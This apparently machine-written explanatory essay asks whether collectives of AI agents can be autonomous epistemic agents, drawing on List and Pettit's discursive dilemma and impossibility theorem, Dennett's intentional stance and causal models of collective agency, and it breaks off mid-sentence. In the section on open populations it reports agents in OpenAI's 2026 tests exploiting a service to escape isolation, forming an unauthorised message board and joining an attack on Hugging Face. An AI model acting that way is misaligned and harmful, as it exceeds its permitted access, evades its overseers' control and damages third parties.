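# Can a collective of AI systems be an autonomous epistemic agent?

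## What the question asks

An AI collective is a group of AI systems in which the output of one affects the work of another. Companies and universities now use such groups for research, which revives the old philosophical question of whether a group can itself hold beliefs and know things. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical case. Anthropic makes the Claude language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and its research feature uses several instances of Claude at once to answer a question. A user might ask who sits on the boards of all the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. One instance, the lead agent, plans the search and starts several subagents, each with its own part. The subagents search the web in parallel and return condensed findings.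 The lead agent combines these and starts more subagents if it finds gaps. A citation agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources, and the user receives one document. A single agent that ran its searches one at a time failed to find the answer to the same question.

Suppose the report lists someone as a member of a company's board. The subagent that read the company's web page saw only its own part of the search. The lead agent wrote the sentence but may never have opened the page. Anthropic's engineers wrote the instructions on which sources to prefer, but they have probably never heard of the company. So who judged that the claim was true? The question is easier for board membership, which can be looked up. It is harder when agents ask whether a drug is safe, because the conclusion depends on weighing evidence, and the weighing happens in several places.

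Such groups have grown quickly. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes two systems, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, in which teams of agents criticise one another's proposals while human experts oversee them. Gusev and Bernal Neira's *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two much larger efforts in mathematics. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a Claude model had coordinated about sixty subagents in work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain points of a function all lie on one line. The model proved that more than 66 per cent of the points lie there, compared with about 42 per cent in the best earlier result, but it did not prove the conjecture. In September OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had produced a proof in 88 hours that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Mathematicians had not finished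 reviewing that proof when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote.

### Agents, epistemic agents and collectives

Engineers and philosophers use the word "agent" differently. To an engineer, an AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, so it can take many steps towards a goal. A philosopher usually means something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its representations to pursue them, which is roughly the definition in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021). Whether AI agents are also agents in the philosopher's sense is disputed. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) finds good reasons to say that many AI systems are. Barandiaran and Almendros, whose work appears in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), apply stricter conditions from the study of living things and conclude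 that current language models are not agents.

Agency may also come in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break it down into seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has several of these to a small degree, and they see little reason not to call it an agent as long as people keep its limits in mind. They add that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency.

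An epistemic agent gathers evidence, forms judgements from it and revises them when the evidence changes. (*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition based on how a system affects the knowledge around it.) Revision is the hardest of these requirements to meet. A printed encyclopedia, for example, contains thousands of judgements but revises none of them. Anthropic's team of research agents does revise its judgements while it runs, since the lead agent reads what the subagents return and can send out new ones to check it. But the team stops once it delivers its report, so if a company corrects its list of directors the next morning, the report stays the same unless somebody restarts the system. The team can therefore look like an epistemic agent during a twenty-minute run but more like a publication over a week.

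Two or more AI agents form a collective as soon as their outputs affect one another's work, whether or not anyone planned it. Two agents that keep editing the same web page qualify, even if neither has any record of the other. Every agent or person in a collective is a member. A group agent is a collective that is itself an agent, in addition to any agents among its members. Most collectives are presumably not group agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) contrasts a well-organised, synchronised team, which people readily treat as one agent, with a random assortment of individuals who each act independently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conjectures that fully automated corporations could in future become group agents with representations and goals distinct from those of their members, and that such agents could also emerge, unplanned, from a market in AI services.

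A group probably doesn't count as a knower just because it reaches a conclusion that no member could have reached alone. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, give the example of DNA. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on the structure of the molecule, and Watson and Crick had the theoretical tools to turn those constraints into the double helix. The result needed all three, but hardly anybody would say that they made up a fourth scientist who discovered it. A group must have something more than a joint product to be a knower, and people disagree about what that is.

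### Teams, panels and open populations

AI collectives differ in how a conclusion comes about, and this affects where anyone should look for a collective judgement.

In a coordinated team, one agent divides up the work and assembles the results. Anthropic's research feature works like this, and so did the sixty subagents in the Riemann run. As of June 2025, the subagents in Anthropic's system reported only to the lead agent and could not coordinate with each other. The lead agent's report is the obvious place to look for the team's judgement, but that judgement may belong only to the lead agent, with the others acting as its research assistants.

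A panel has no leader who might be doing all the thinking. Its members each give a judgement, and an aggregation rule turns these into one collective judgement. In the simplest version, five AI agents answer the same question and the panel reports whatever at least three of them say. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) describes a research system with a more careful rule. Agents investigate separate questions in parallel, all of them then see all the results, and a finding enters the system's shared store as settled only if several agents corroborate it or an empirical test confirms it. This is meant to stop one agent's mistake from passing unnoticed into later work. But an aggregation rule may be just a few lines of arithmetic, so it seems odd to locate a belief in it.

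Open populations have no leader or fixed rule, only a medium that the members share. *AutoScientists* (2026) comes close to this by design: its agents choose research directions through discussion in shared forums, and no central agent directs the others. Such a population can also form without developers intending it. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, agents exploited a service they could reach from their isolated environments and turned it into an unauthorised message board. Gusev and Bernal Neira report investigators' counts of about 1,200 agents on the board over six days, about 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One agent did a great deal of the coordinating, but *The Hermon Moment* (2026) denies that it was the sovereign author of the project, and does not claim that the board met all the criteria for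 corporate agency. The collective's judgement may have no single location in such a population, so an observer has to decide which of thousands of messages, if any, express it.

Real systems can mix these forms. For example, a coordinated team can put its hardest questions to a panel, and a population can elect a coordinator.

### Autonomy from members and autonomy from makers

"Autonomous" also has two meanings here, and a collective can be autonomous in one sense but not the other. A collective is autonomous from its members when their judgements on a question do not determine the collective's judgement on that question. It is autonomous from its makers when it can set or revise its aims and methods without direction from the people who built or run it.

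Suppose an engineer sets up a panel of three AI agents to decide whether a medical trial shows that a drug works. Under the engineer's rule, the panel votes separately on whether the trial assigned patients to treatment at random and whether the treated patients recovered faster. If both votes pass, the panel concludes that the trial shows the drug works. Otherwise, it concludes that the trial does not show this. Each member applies the same rule to its own two answers.

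| | Random assignment? | Faster recovery? | Does the trial show that the drug works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
| Member C | no | yes | no |
| Panel | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | yes |

Two of the three members think that the trial does not show that the drug works, but the panel concludes that it does. If member B changes its mind on both preliminary questions, rejecting random assignment and accepting faster recovery, its own conclusion is still no. All three members' final verdicts stay the same, but the vote on random assignment now fails and the panel's conclusion changes to no. The members' final verdicts alone therefore do not determine the panel's. This gives the panel a modest autonomy from its members, since its conclusion still depends entirely on what they think about the two preliminary questions. List points to formal results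 which indicate that the effect is not limited to this example, since a group may be able to keep its judgements rational only if it stops settling each question by its members' views on that question alone.

The same panel has no autonomy from its makers. The engineer picked the question, the members and the rule, and the panel cannot change any of them.

The reverse case is a population of AI agents that, without instructions from anyone, chooses its own topics and drops methods that work poorly, but settles every question by a simple majority vote on that question. It has considerable autonomy from its makers but none from its members, because the members' votes on a question completely determine the collective's answer.

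*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grades it in six levels. At the lowest level, a system can act only as its principal (the person or people in charge of it) dictates. In the middle, it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input on critical decisions, and at the highest level it does everything without oversight. The scale measures how closely somebody supervises the work, so a system could rank high on it and still pursue an aim that its makers or somebody else gave it. Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most of the goals of existing AI systems, and that the systems' freedom extends to sub-goals and plans.

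Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their own swarms of agents a scope, in some cases a whole field, along with access to papers and computing tools. They told the agents to make real progress and not stop, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more notes, draft papers and formal proofs than the researchers could check, in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The agents chose the problems and how to approach them, within a scope and overall aim set by people. The July message board is harder to classify. OpenAI said that its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", but this does not establish whether the agents had adopted a new aim or were pursuing an old one by forbidden means.

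### Consciousness, responsibility and legal status

Being an epistemic agent is different from being conscious, morally responsible or a legal person. To be conscious is to have experiences. List holds that agency depends on what a system's states do, and that a corporation could therefore have beliefs and goals in the relevant sense without feeling anything. On his account, a morally responsible agent must also be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to that judgement, and must have enough information and control to do so. A dog that sniffs out a hidden ball gathers evidence and acts on it, but we don't hold it morally responsible for what it does.

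The law can grant legal personhood to beings and bodies that conduct no inquiries. Fourie notes that newborn children have it, although they cannot make contracts. A shell company with no staff has it too. A court could therefore grant or refuse an AI collective legal personhood without deciding whether the collective knows anything.

Not everyone accepts that these things can be separated so neatly. Some philosophers think that only a conscious mind can believe anything, and others that knowing a claim requires being able to answer for it. Their disagreement with List is part of a wider debate with five main positions. The first holds that a collective is an agent if its structure gives it representations, goals and a way to act on them. The second holds that a collective is an agent if treating it as one lets an observer predict what it will do. The third, held by sceptics about group minds,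 is that only individual minds have beliefs, and that a collective has at most as-if beliefs, which observers ascribe to it because doing so is useful. The fourth starts from biology and requires an agent to maintain itself, as a living cell does when it keeps up its own boundary and can die if it fails. The fifth requires a knower to answer for its judgements by giving reasons when challenged and withdrawing the judgements when those reasons fail.

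## The view that the right organisation is enough

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right, though they don't claim that such groups have a shared consciousness. They think that such a group's organisation lets it keep track of how things are, pursue aims and act, as any agent does. A company does this with people and procedures. If organisation is what matters, a collective of AI agents should be able to do it too.

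### Three conditions for agency

List counts something as an intentional agent if it meets three conditions. It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs; it has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals; and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals, guided by those beliefs. Somebody who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three. So does a company that keeps sales forecasts, has a profit target and changes its prices to reach it.

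These conditions describe what a state does and leave open what it is made of. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) calls this a functional conception of agency and reads the three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) uses an argument from science to answer the sceptic who sees talk of group agents as only a convenient way of talking about managers and shareholders. Economists explain what firms do by assuming that firms maximise expected profit given their beliefs about the market, and some theorists of international relations explain states similarly. If scientists cannot explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, there is provisional reason to think that it is one, just as there is reason to believe in a physical force that physicists need in their explanations. The argument excludes many groups, such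 as pedestrians on a street. It also excludes workers on strike, because an observer can explain a strike by what each worker wants and does. List treats explanatory success as evidence of agency, while a rival view holds that agency consists in that success.

This argument is so far weaker for AI collectives, because no science of them is as established as the economics of the firm. Someone who wants to know why Anthropic's research feature left a director out of its report can try to trace the mistake through the messages between the lead agent and its subagents. The case for AI collectives therefore rests mostly on the three conditions, and the first is hard to meet when members disagree.

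### Three reviewers and an inconsistent panel

Suppose three AI agents review a scientific result. Each judges whether the data are sound, whether the analysis is valid and whether the result is established. They all agree that the result is established if and only if the data are sound and the analysis is valid. The panel then takes a majority vote on each question.

| | Data sound? | Analysis valid? | Result established? |
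|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The answers follow the same pattern as in the drug trial, but this panel also votes on the conclusion, which the drug-trial panel never did. It accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them, although no reviewer has made a mistake in logic. This happens because A and B form the majority on the data, A and C form the majority on the analysis, and only A belongs to both majorities.

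Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general version the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons from shared grounds to a conclusion. It can also arise when any one of the grounds is enough for the conclusion. Suppose a defendant deserves a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and a third neither. A majority then favours a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

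In one of Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Three employees each accept two of these claims and reject one, and each rejects a different one. Every claim therefore has majority support, yet all three employees reject the pay sacrifice.

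A group can also run into the problem by voting on separate occasions. Pettit describes a political party that resolves in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to increase its other spending. Some members would pay for extra defence by cutting elsewhere, some would cut defence to pay for other things, and some would raise taxes to pay for both. Each of these budgets is coherent, but majority votes can commit the party to more of both kinds of spending with no new taxes. An AI collective that keeps a shared store of findings faces the same risk, since agents may vote on Friday on a claim whose truth depends on what other agents settled on Monday.

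Pettit thinks that a group with a purpose cannot tolerate such contradictions for long, because actions based on conflicting judgements cannot all serve the same purpose. Suppose a laboratory acts on the reviewers' verdicts. The first two imply that it should build on the result, but the third implies that it shouldn't. Such a panel has trouble representing how things are, and even more trouble acting on its representations.

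### The impossibility theorem

A cleverer voting rule would not necessarily help, because List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that a large class of rules fail. They consider a group of at least two members and a set of statements that includes two basic statements, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. An example is the set "the data are sound", "the analysis is valid", "the result is established" and "the result is not established".

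They assume that every member is rational in three respects, and they ask for a rule that makes the group rational in the same respects. A complete set of judgements takes a side on every question. A consistent one never accepts both a statement and its denial. A deductively closed one includes everything in the set of statements that follows from what it already accepts. They then place three conditions on the rule:

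- *Universal domain*: the rule has to work for any combination of answers that rational members could give. A rule that works only when the reviewers happen to agree doesn't qualify.
- *Anonymity*: the outcome stays the same if members swap their sets of answers. It can matter how many reviewers accept a statement, but not which ones.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on the members' judgements on that same statement, and it does so in the same way for every statement. If a simple majority settles whether the data are sound, then a simple majority also settles whether the result is established.

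The theorem is that no rule can meet all three conditions and always produce a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of group judgements.

The example of the three reviewers shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the panel accepts a statement depends only on how many members support it, so the panel must treat statements with equal support the same way. A and B support "The data are sound", A and C support "The analysis is valid", and B and C support "The result is not established". Each statement has two supporters, so the panel must accept all three or none.

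If the collective accepts all three, the first two imply that the result is established, which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the result is established, since it has not accepted the denial. But that implies that the data are sound, which it has not accepted either.

The proof extends to any larger panel with an odd number of members. Each step adds one reviewer who answers yes to all three questions and one who answers no to all three. Each of the three statements gains one supporter, so they remain tied. With an even number of members, the panel can split equally over whether the result is established. It must then accept both that statement and its denial, or neither.

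The proof applies to rules that require two-thirds support or unanimity as well as to majority voting, and even to a rule that always adopts the minority's view. A defender of simple voting rules would do better to challenge the proof's conditions. List and Pettit find universal domain hard to contest and anonymity compelling, but they admit that systematicity is demanding. It requires a group to treat a conclusion exactly like the premises that support it, and a group may have good reasons not to do that. Later theorists have proved similar results with other conditions in place of systematicity.

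The theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements, whereas AI agents can also report probabilities. Suppose that each reviewer is certain of its answers and that the panel averages the reviewers' probabilities. The panel gives a probability of two-thirds to the data being sound, two-thirds to the analysis being valid and one-third to both being true. These probabilities are coherent, so averaging avoids the theorem. But the laboratory eventually has to decide what to treat as true. If it accepts every statement with a probability above one-half, it accepts that the data are sound, that the analysis is valid and that the result is not established, which is the original contradiction.

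### Ways out

A group that wants consistent judgements has to give up one of the conditions on its rule for combining members' judgements or ask for less than full rationality. List and Pettit describe six ways to do this and think the first four could work in practice.

The group can give up universal domain and rely on its members to disagree only in ways that majority voting can handle. Majority voting gives consistent judgements if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. The group then adopts the judgements of the member in the middle. Reviewers A, B and C cannot form such a line, because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end. If C had answered no to everything, the order A, B, C would have worked, and the panel would have agreed with B. Discussion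 may help members form such a line. Reviewers that run on the same model may also form one more easily than people do, although their agreement may then be poor evidence that they are right.

Giving up anonymity means giving some members' judgements more weight than others'. In the simplest case, one member's judgements become the group's, and the group is as consistent as that member. A milder version lets a leader step in only when the votes conflict, and the other members can appeal. List and Pettit see something like this in companies, where directors have the authority to keep the company's positions coherent but shareholders can revolt. Anthropic's research team is closer to the simple case, because the lead agent writes the report. But the team may then have no judgements of its own. If the report always contains whatever the lead agent concludes, that one member's view on each question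 determines the team's view, so the team has no autonomy from its members.

Giving up systematicity lets the group treat some statements as premises and others as conclusions. Under a premise-based rule, the reviewers vote on the data and the analysis, and the panel infers the rest. This rule gives consistent results as long as no premise's truth or falsity follows from the others. It also requires the members to agree on what the premises are, and List and Pettit point out that people often don't. One reviewer would start from the data, while another who is confident that a result is wrong may infer that something is wrong with the data.

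The group can also give up completeness and accept only statements with unusually strong support. If it faces *k* questions and accepts only answers that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support, it cannot contradict itself. With three questions, each accepted answer needs the support of more than two-thirds of the members. Fewer than a third then disagree with any one answer, so at least one member agrees with all three. Since that member is consistent, the three answers are too. *AI-Supervisor* follows the same general idea by requiring that several agents corroborate a finding or that a test confirm it.

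Strong support is a sensible requirement for a library of settled results, but it can prevent a group from acting when it has to. With three reviewers, more than two-thirds means all three. The reviewers in the table don't all agree on anything, so the panel would have no view on the data, the analysis or the result.

List and Pettit consider the last two options unattractive. A group could tolerate contradictions, or it could avoid noticing them by refusing to draw conclusions from what it accepts. Neither kind of group could use its judgements to guide action. An AI collective could miss its contradictions by accident if thousands of agents add findings to a store and none checks how the findings fit together.

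### A conclusion that most members reject

List and Pettit rely most heavily on the premise-based rule to argue that a group can have a mind of its own. Under this rule, the panel concludes that the result is established, although reviewers B and C both think it isn't. Whether the panel is more likely to be right than the majority of its reviewers is a separate question.

If Pettit's worker-owned company uses the premise-based rule, it decides to give up the pay rise even though every employee rejects the idea. Pettit imagines the chairperson announcing that the company's intention is now fixed, when no employee yet intends to make the sacrifice. Employees will form such intentions afterwards, because the company can act only through them, but those intentions result from the company's decision and cannot be what it consists of.

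Both groups are autonomous from their members in the same way as the drug-trial panel. Such a group's judgement on one question depends on its members' answers to several questions. List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, call this "set-wise" rather than "proposition-wise" dependence and see nothing mysterious in it.

Pettit has a further reason for calling such a group a subject. He holds that a system has beliefs only if it keeps them coherent over time. If it believes one thing and learns that a second follows from it, it has to accept the second or give up something else. A group that just adopts the latest majority view on each question can fail to do this even when all of its members are careful thinkers. A group that lets its earlier judgements constrain its later ones can succeed, but sometimes only by overruling its members. Pettit thinks a group has to accept this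 gap between its judgements and its members' to have a coherent point of view at all. He contrasts a political party with the population in an opinion poll. People expect a party that supports both lower taxes and more spending on everything to resolve the contradiction, but nobody expects this of the public when polls show that it wants both.

One worry is that treating the group as an agent in addition to its members counts the same thing twice. Pettit replies that the group cannot exist without its members but can hold attitudes that none of them holds, so a list of agents that omitted the group would be incomplete.

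Still, the reviewers' panel has little autonomy. Anyone can work out its verdict from the reviewers' answers, and a spreadsheet that tallied votes on the premises would just as often produce a verdict that most of the voters reject. Nobody would call the spreadsheet an agent for that reason. A group whose verdicts differ from its members' verdicts becomes a plausible agent only when it also has a purpose, keeps track of what it has already concluded and acts on its conclusions. The dilemma explains why such a group may have to overrule its members, but it doesn't give the group these other features.

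Kornhauser and Sager (2004), the legal scholars who identified the problem in courts, argue that in a paradoxical case a group can vote its way to rational attitudes about the reasons or about the outcomes, but not both. An idealised individual could be rational about both. If integrity requires that much, they conclude, perfect integrity is impossible for groups. But a premise-based panel does have consistent views about the reasons and the outcome, because it derives its view of the outcome from its votes on the reasons instead of voting on the outcome itself. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a group's judgement on a question has to come from a vote on that question. It is hard to see why it must, since a person can infer a conclusion from two premises without holding a separate inner vote on the conclusion.

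### From companies to AI collectives

The philosopher Peter French had already argued in the 1980s that a company's organisation can make it an agent, and List treats his work as the classic defence of corporate responsibility. French located the company's agency in what he called its "corporate internal decision structure". This consists mainly of a chart of positions and powers, which specifies who may decide what, and a set of rules, usually found in company policy, for recognising when a decision counts as the company's own. A purchasing manager's signature counts as the company's when she signs a contract within her authority and in line with policy, but not when she signs a mortgage for her house.

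French's account explains which acts belong to the company, whereas List notes that he and Pettit put more emphasis on how a group combines its members' attitudes. An AI collective needs an answer to both questions. Anthropic's team of research agents has a simple recognition rule, since the lead agent's report counts as the team's answer and a subagent's notes do not. The agents on the July message board may have had no such rule, in which case there may be no fact about which messages expressed the group's judgement.

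List's 2021 paper connects this tradition to AI. He argues that agents can have at least three kinds of hardware: biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in organised groups. On this view, a company is a special case of artificial intelligence, made of people and procedures instead of circuits. Companies and AI systems both combine inputs from several sources, have to keep their judgements coherent, and revise them when new information arrives. The comparison fits the earlier theory well, since List and Pettit use a robot as their motivating example of an agent in their 2011 book *Group Agency*.

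List mostly compares groups of people with individual AI systems. He observes that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems tend to focus more on how the agents interact than on whether the whole becomes an agent. But his argument extends to AI collectives. If the right organisation can turn a group of people into an agent, and if electronic hardware is no obstacle to agency, then the right organisation should be able to turn a group of AI agents into an agent too.

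The extension has a weak point concerning what the group's judgements mean. Pettit considers the objection that a system can't have beliefs unless something, such as natural selection or training, gives them a definite content. He replies that a human group's judgements get their content from its members' words, which already have a meaning. That reply is less secure for an AI collective, because some people doubt that language models mean anything by their words. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't help here, because it applies to patterns of yes and no regardless of what produces them.

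List also points out that a company depends on its members more strictly than an AI system depends on its designers. Fixing everything about the members fixes everything about the company, including its attitudes. This is why he and Pettit needed a theorem to show that the company's attitudes are not just its members' attitudes added up. Designers create an AI system and influence how it behaves, but their attitudes don't make up its attitudes, so List sees no need for a similar theorem.

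An AI collective is made up of its members and caused by its makers. The theorem therefore helps to explain how a collective can have autonomy from its members, but has no bearing on whether it has autonomy from its makers.

### Whether the conditions are too easy to meet

List concedes that a thermostat can be read as meeting all three conditions. One of its states represents the current temperature, another represents the target temperature, and it switches the heating on or off to bring the first into line with the second. Critics may take this as proof that the conditions are too weak, because if a thermostat is an agent, calling an AI collective an agent means very little.

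List replies that agents lie on a spectrum, from very basic systems to human beings. This reply is consistent, and Chai and Railton say something similar about robot vacuum cleaners, but it changes what the theory can be used for. Meeting the three conditions becomes a low bar, and the interesting question is how much more a system can do.

Pettit's demand for coherence over time is a more useful test of epistemic agency than the three conditions alone. A thermostat measures and updates, so it responds to evidence in a minimal way. But it tracks only temperature, so it has no second belief that could conflict with the first, and it cannot suspect that its sensor is broken.

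The panel of reviewers does a little better because it holds three connected judgements and its rule keeps them consistent. But it gathers no evidence of its own and never reopens a case, so it is arguably closer to the thermostat than to a company. A collective that compared new findings with old ones, noticed a conflict and sent two of its members to find out which was wrong would be much further along the spectrum. List and Pettit's theory allows for such a collective, but a group could meet their minimum conditions without being one.

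### Whether the designer is really the one who decides

The second objection is that an engineer chose the panel's rule, so the panel's conclusions are really the engineer's. The next table shows how much this choice matters by keeping the three reviewers' answers the same in every row and changing only the rule.

| Rule | Data sound? | Analysis valid? | Result established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and infer the conclusion | yes | yes | yes |
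| Vote on the data and the result, and infer the rest | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer A decides | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer C decides | no | yes | no |
| Accept only unanimous answers | no view | no view | no view |

An engineer who could guess how the reviewers would answer, and who wanted the result to pass, would know which rule to pick.

Pettit considers a version of this worry, in which a system appears to be a subject only because somebody controls it remotely or rigged its responses in advance. He answers that an organised group forms its judgements internally. List compares designers to parents, who strongly shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. He adds that some AI systems may have no designer, because they evolved in an artificial environment.

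These replies refute the claim that the panel's verdicts are always the engineer's own. An engineer who writes the rule before anyone has collected the data doesn't know what the panel will conclude, and may later disagree with it. Choosing a group's decision rule doesn't amount to choosing its decisions, unless the designer can predict the votes.

But the comparison with parents assumes a grown child, who can reject what their parents taught them. This panel cannot reject its rule, so it has no more autonomy from its makers than the drug-trial panel had.

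We cannot reasonably demand that any group, human or not, choose all of its own rules. Pettit points out that members cannot vote on every procedure, since each vote needs a procedure of its own and the chain would never end. He says the members of a human group can tacitly endorse rules they never voted on, because they could object or leave and they choose not to. The three AI reviewers can do neither unless an engineer has given them a way to. A human committee that used the same rule would therefore have a kind of control over it that the panel lacks. The panel would gain some of that control if its members could propose a new rule and adopt it under the old one.

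## The view that a collective is an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does

The second position goes further than List's and holds that being an agent is nothing more than being predictable when treated as one. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. An observer who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly in light of them.

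Suppose an observer wants to predict whether Anthropic's team of research agents will open a company's own website before it names the company's directors. The physical stance would require calculating how charges move through the chips, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the observer would read the engineers' instructions about which sources to prefer. From the intentional stance, the observer would reason that the team wants a correct list, believes company websites are reliable, and will therefore open the website. The design stance works well here because the engineers wrote an instruction that covers the case, but the intentional stance becomes more useful when the agents meet a situation nobody planned for.

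Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, applies the stance to groups in *Hierarchical Agency*. He says he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real "superagent" from a number of agents that happen to be together. For now, he asks whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent. It usually does for a company, but a crowd in a shopping mall is easier to predict by thinking about the individual shoppers. He is most interested in hierarchical agency, where it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents.

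Kulveit wants a mathematical theory of such cases and sets three requirements for it. The whole and its parts have to be the same type of object, so a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would not qualify. The theory has to be able to describe real situations, including superagents that gain agency by making their members less agentic, and conflicts between levels. It also has to represent beliefs and goals, and allow a company to have a different view of the world from its employees.

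### Agents as mechanisms that respond

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, contains a formal theory of this kind. It starts from causal models, which list the variables in a system and how each depends on the others. Every variable has a mechanism, the rule that produces its value, and a change in one mechanism can change another. For example, a driver's route to work is a variable, and its mechanism is the driver's rule for choosing it, such as "take the bridge unless there is traffic". If the city introduces a toll on the bridge, the driver may adopt a different rule.

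A utility function *U* gives a number to each way that the variables could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Let *c* be the context, meaning the settings of all the other mechanisms, and let *F*(*c*) be the rule that a mechanism adopts in that context. The mechanism is an agent with utility *U* if

*F*(*c*) ∈ arg maxₛ E[*U* | *s*, *c*] for every context *c*.

Here *s* ranges over the rules the mechanism could adopt, and E is the expected value. In words, the mechanism always adopts a rule that does at least as well, on average, as any other rule would in the same context. Game theorists call this a best response. The theory also allows other standards of rationality, such as choosing a rule that is nearly the best.

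This definition is too broad if *U* can be any function. If *U* is always zero, every rule ties for best, so every mechanism always makes a best response. Even a boulder then counts as a perfectly rational agent that is indifferent to everything. Describing the boulder this way never leads to a false prediction because it leads to no predictions.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also responds differently to the same direct inputs in at least two contexts, meaning that the variable's probability distribution given those inputs differs between the contexts. The driver qualifies because the toll changes which route the driver takes in the same traffic. Neither the boulder nor a simple thermostat qualifies. The thermostat would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody rewired the heater to blow cold air. The definition is stricter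 in this respect than List's three conditions, which a thermostat can meet.

It still leaves a gap, because it requires the rule to change but doesn't require the change to serve any purpose. A driver who switched routes for no reason whenever the toll changed would still count as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility. Calling something an agent is therefore informative only if the utility function rules out some things it might have done.

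### When many agents can count as one

The same definition applies to a group if a simpler model that treats the group as a single agent is a valid abstraction of the detailed model of its members. To check this, a modeller matches each variable in the simple model to one or more variables in the detailed model. The modeller also needs one translation for the variables' values and another for interventions, which are changes someone makes to the mechanisms.

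The abstraction is valid if two ways of calculating the effect of a change agree. The first is to make the change in the detailed model, work out what happens and summarise the outcome in the terms of the simple model. The second is to translate the change into the simple model's terms and work out what happens there. Both must give the same probabilities for every change that the translation covers, and also when nobody changes anything. This is a harder test than fitting a group's past behaviour, because the simple model must also correctly predict what the group would do if somebody interfered with it.

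Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with actor-critic learning, a standard method for training AI systems. One component, the actor, chooses an action. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. The other, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither aims at the reward itself.

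Suppose action 1 leads to a sunny state with probability 0.3 and action 2 with probability 0.8. Otherwise the state is rainy. A reward follows with probability 0.9 in the sunny state and 0.1 in the rainy one. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for action 1. The table gives all the critic's predictions, including those after the two reward probabilities are swapped.

| | Prediction for action 1 | Prediction for action 2 | Actor's choice | Choice with the most expected reward |
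|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun pays more | 0.34 | 0.74 | action 2 | action 2 |
| Rain pays more | 0.66 | 0.26 | action 1 | action 1 |

A simpler model with one agent that maximises reward gives the right answer in both rows, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it does so for any probabilities. The pair therefore behaves as an agent with a goal that neither component has. This also explains why the system appears to have a reason to influence the state of the world, which had puzzled researchers because analysing the actor and the critic separately suggests that neither has one.

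The result holds only for the changes that the translation covers, which don't include changes to the critic. If somebody damaged the critic so that it overrated action 1, the actor would follow that rating. The simple model has no critic, so it would fail to predict this. The claim that the pair is one agent is therefore a claim about how the pair responds to a certain range of changes.

Sharing a goal is not enough to make two agents into one. Suppose two AI agents are writing a report together and each must choose between format A and format B. The report is worth 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both agents want the report to be as good as possible. If both have settled on A, neither can improve the report by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick B. The one-agent model is therefore not a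 valid abstraction, because it leaves out an outcome that the pair can reach.

The pair does become a single agent in the formal sense if each member instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, in which case both pick B. Giving every member of an AI collective the same goal therefore does not necessarily make the collective a group agent, because how the members reason about one another also matters.

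### When a group cannot be an agent

A theory that can find agents in groups should also be able to rule them out. Proposition 16 of *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* does this for some groups. It concerns a strong abstraction, which is a valid abstraction in which every possible setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed model. A mechanism in the simple model cannot then be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

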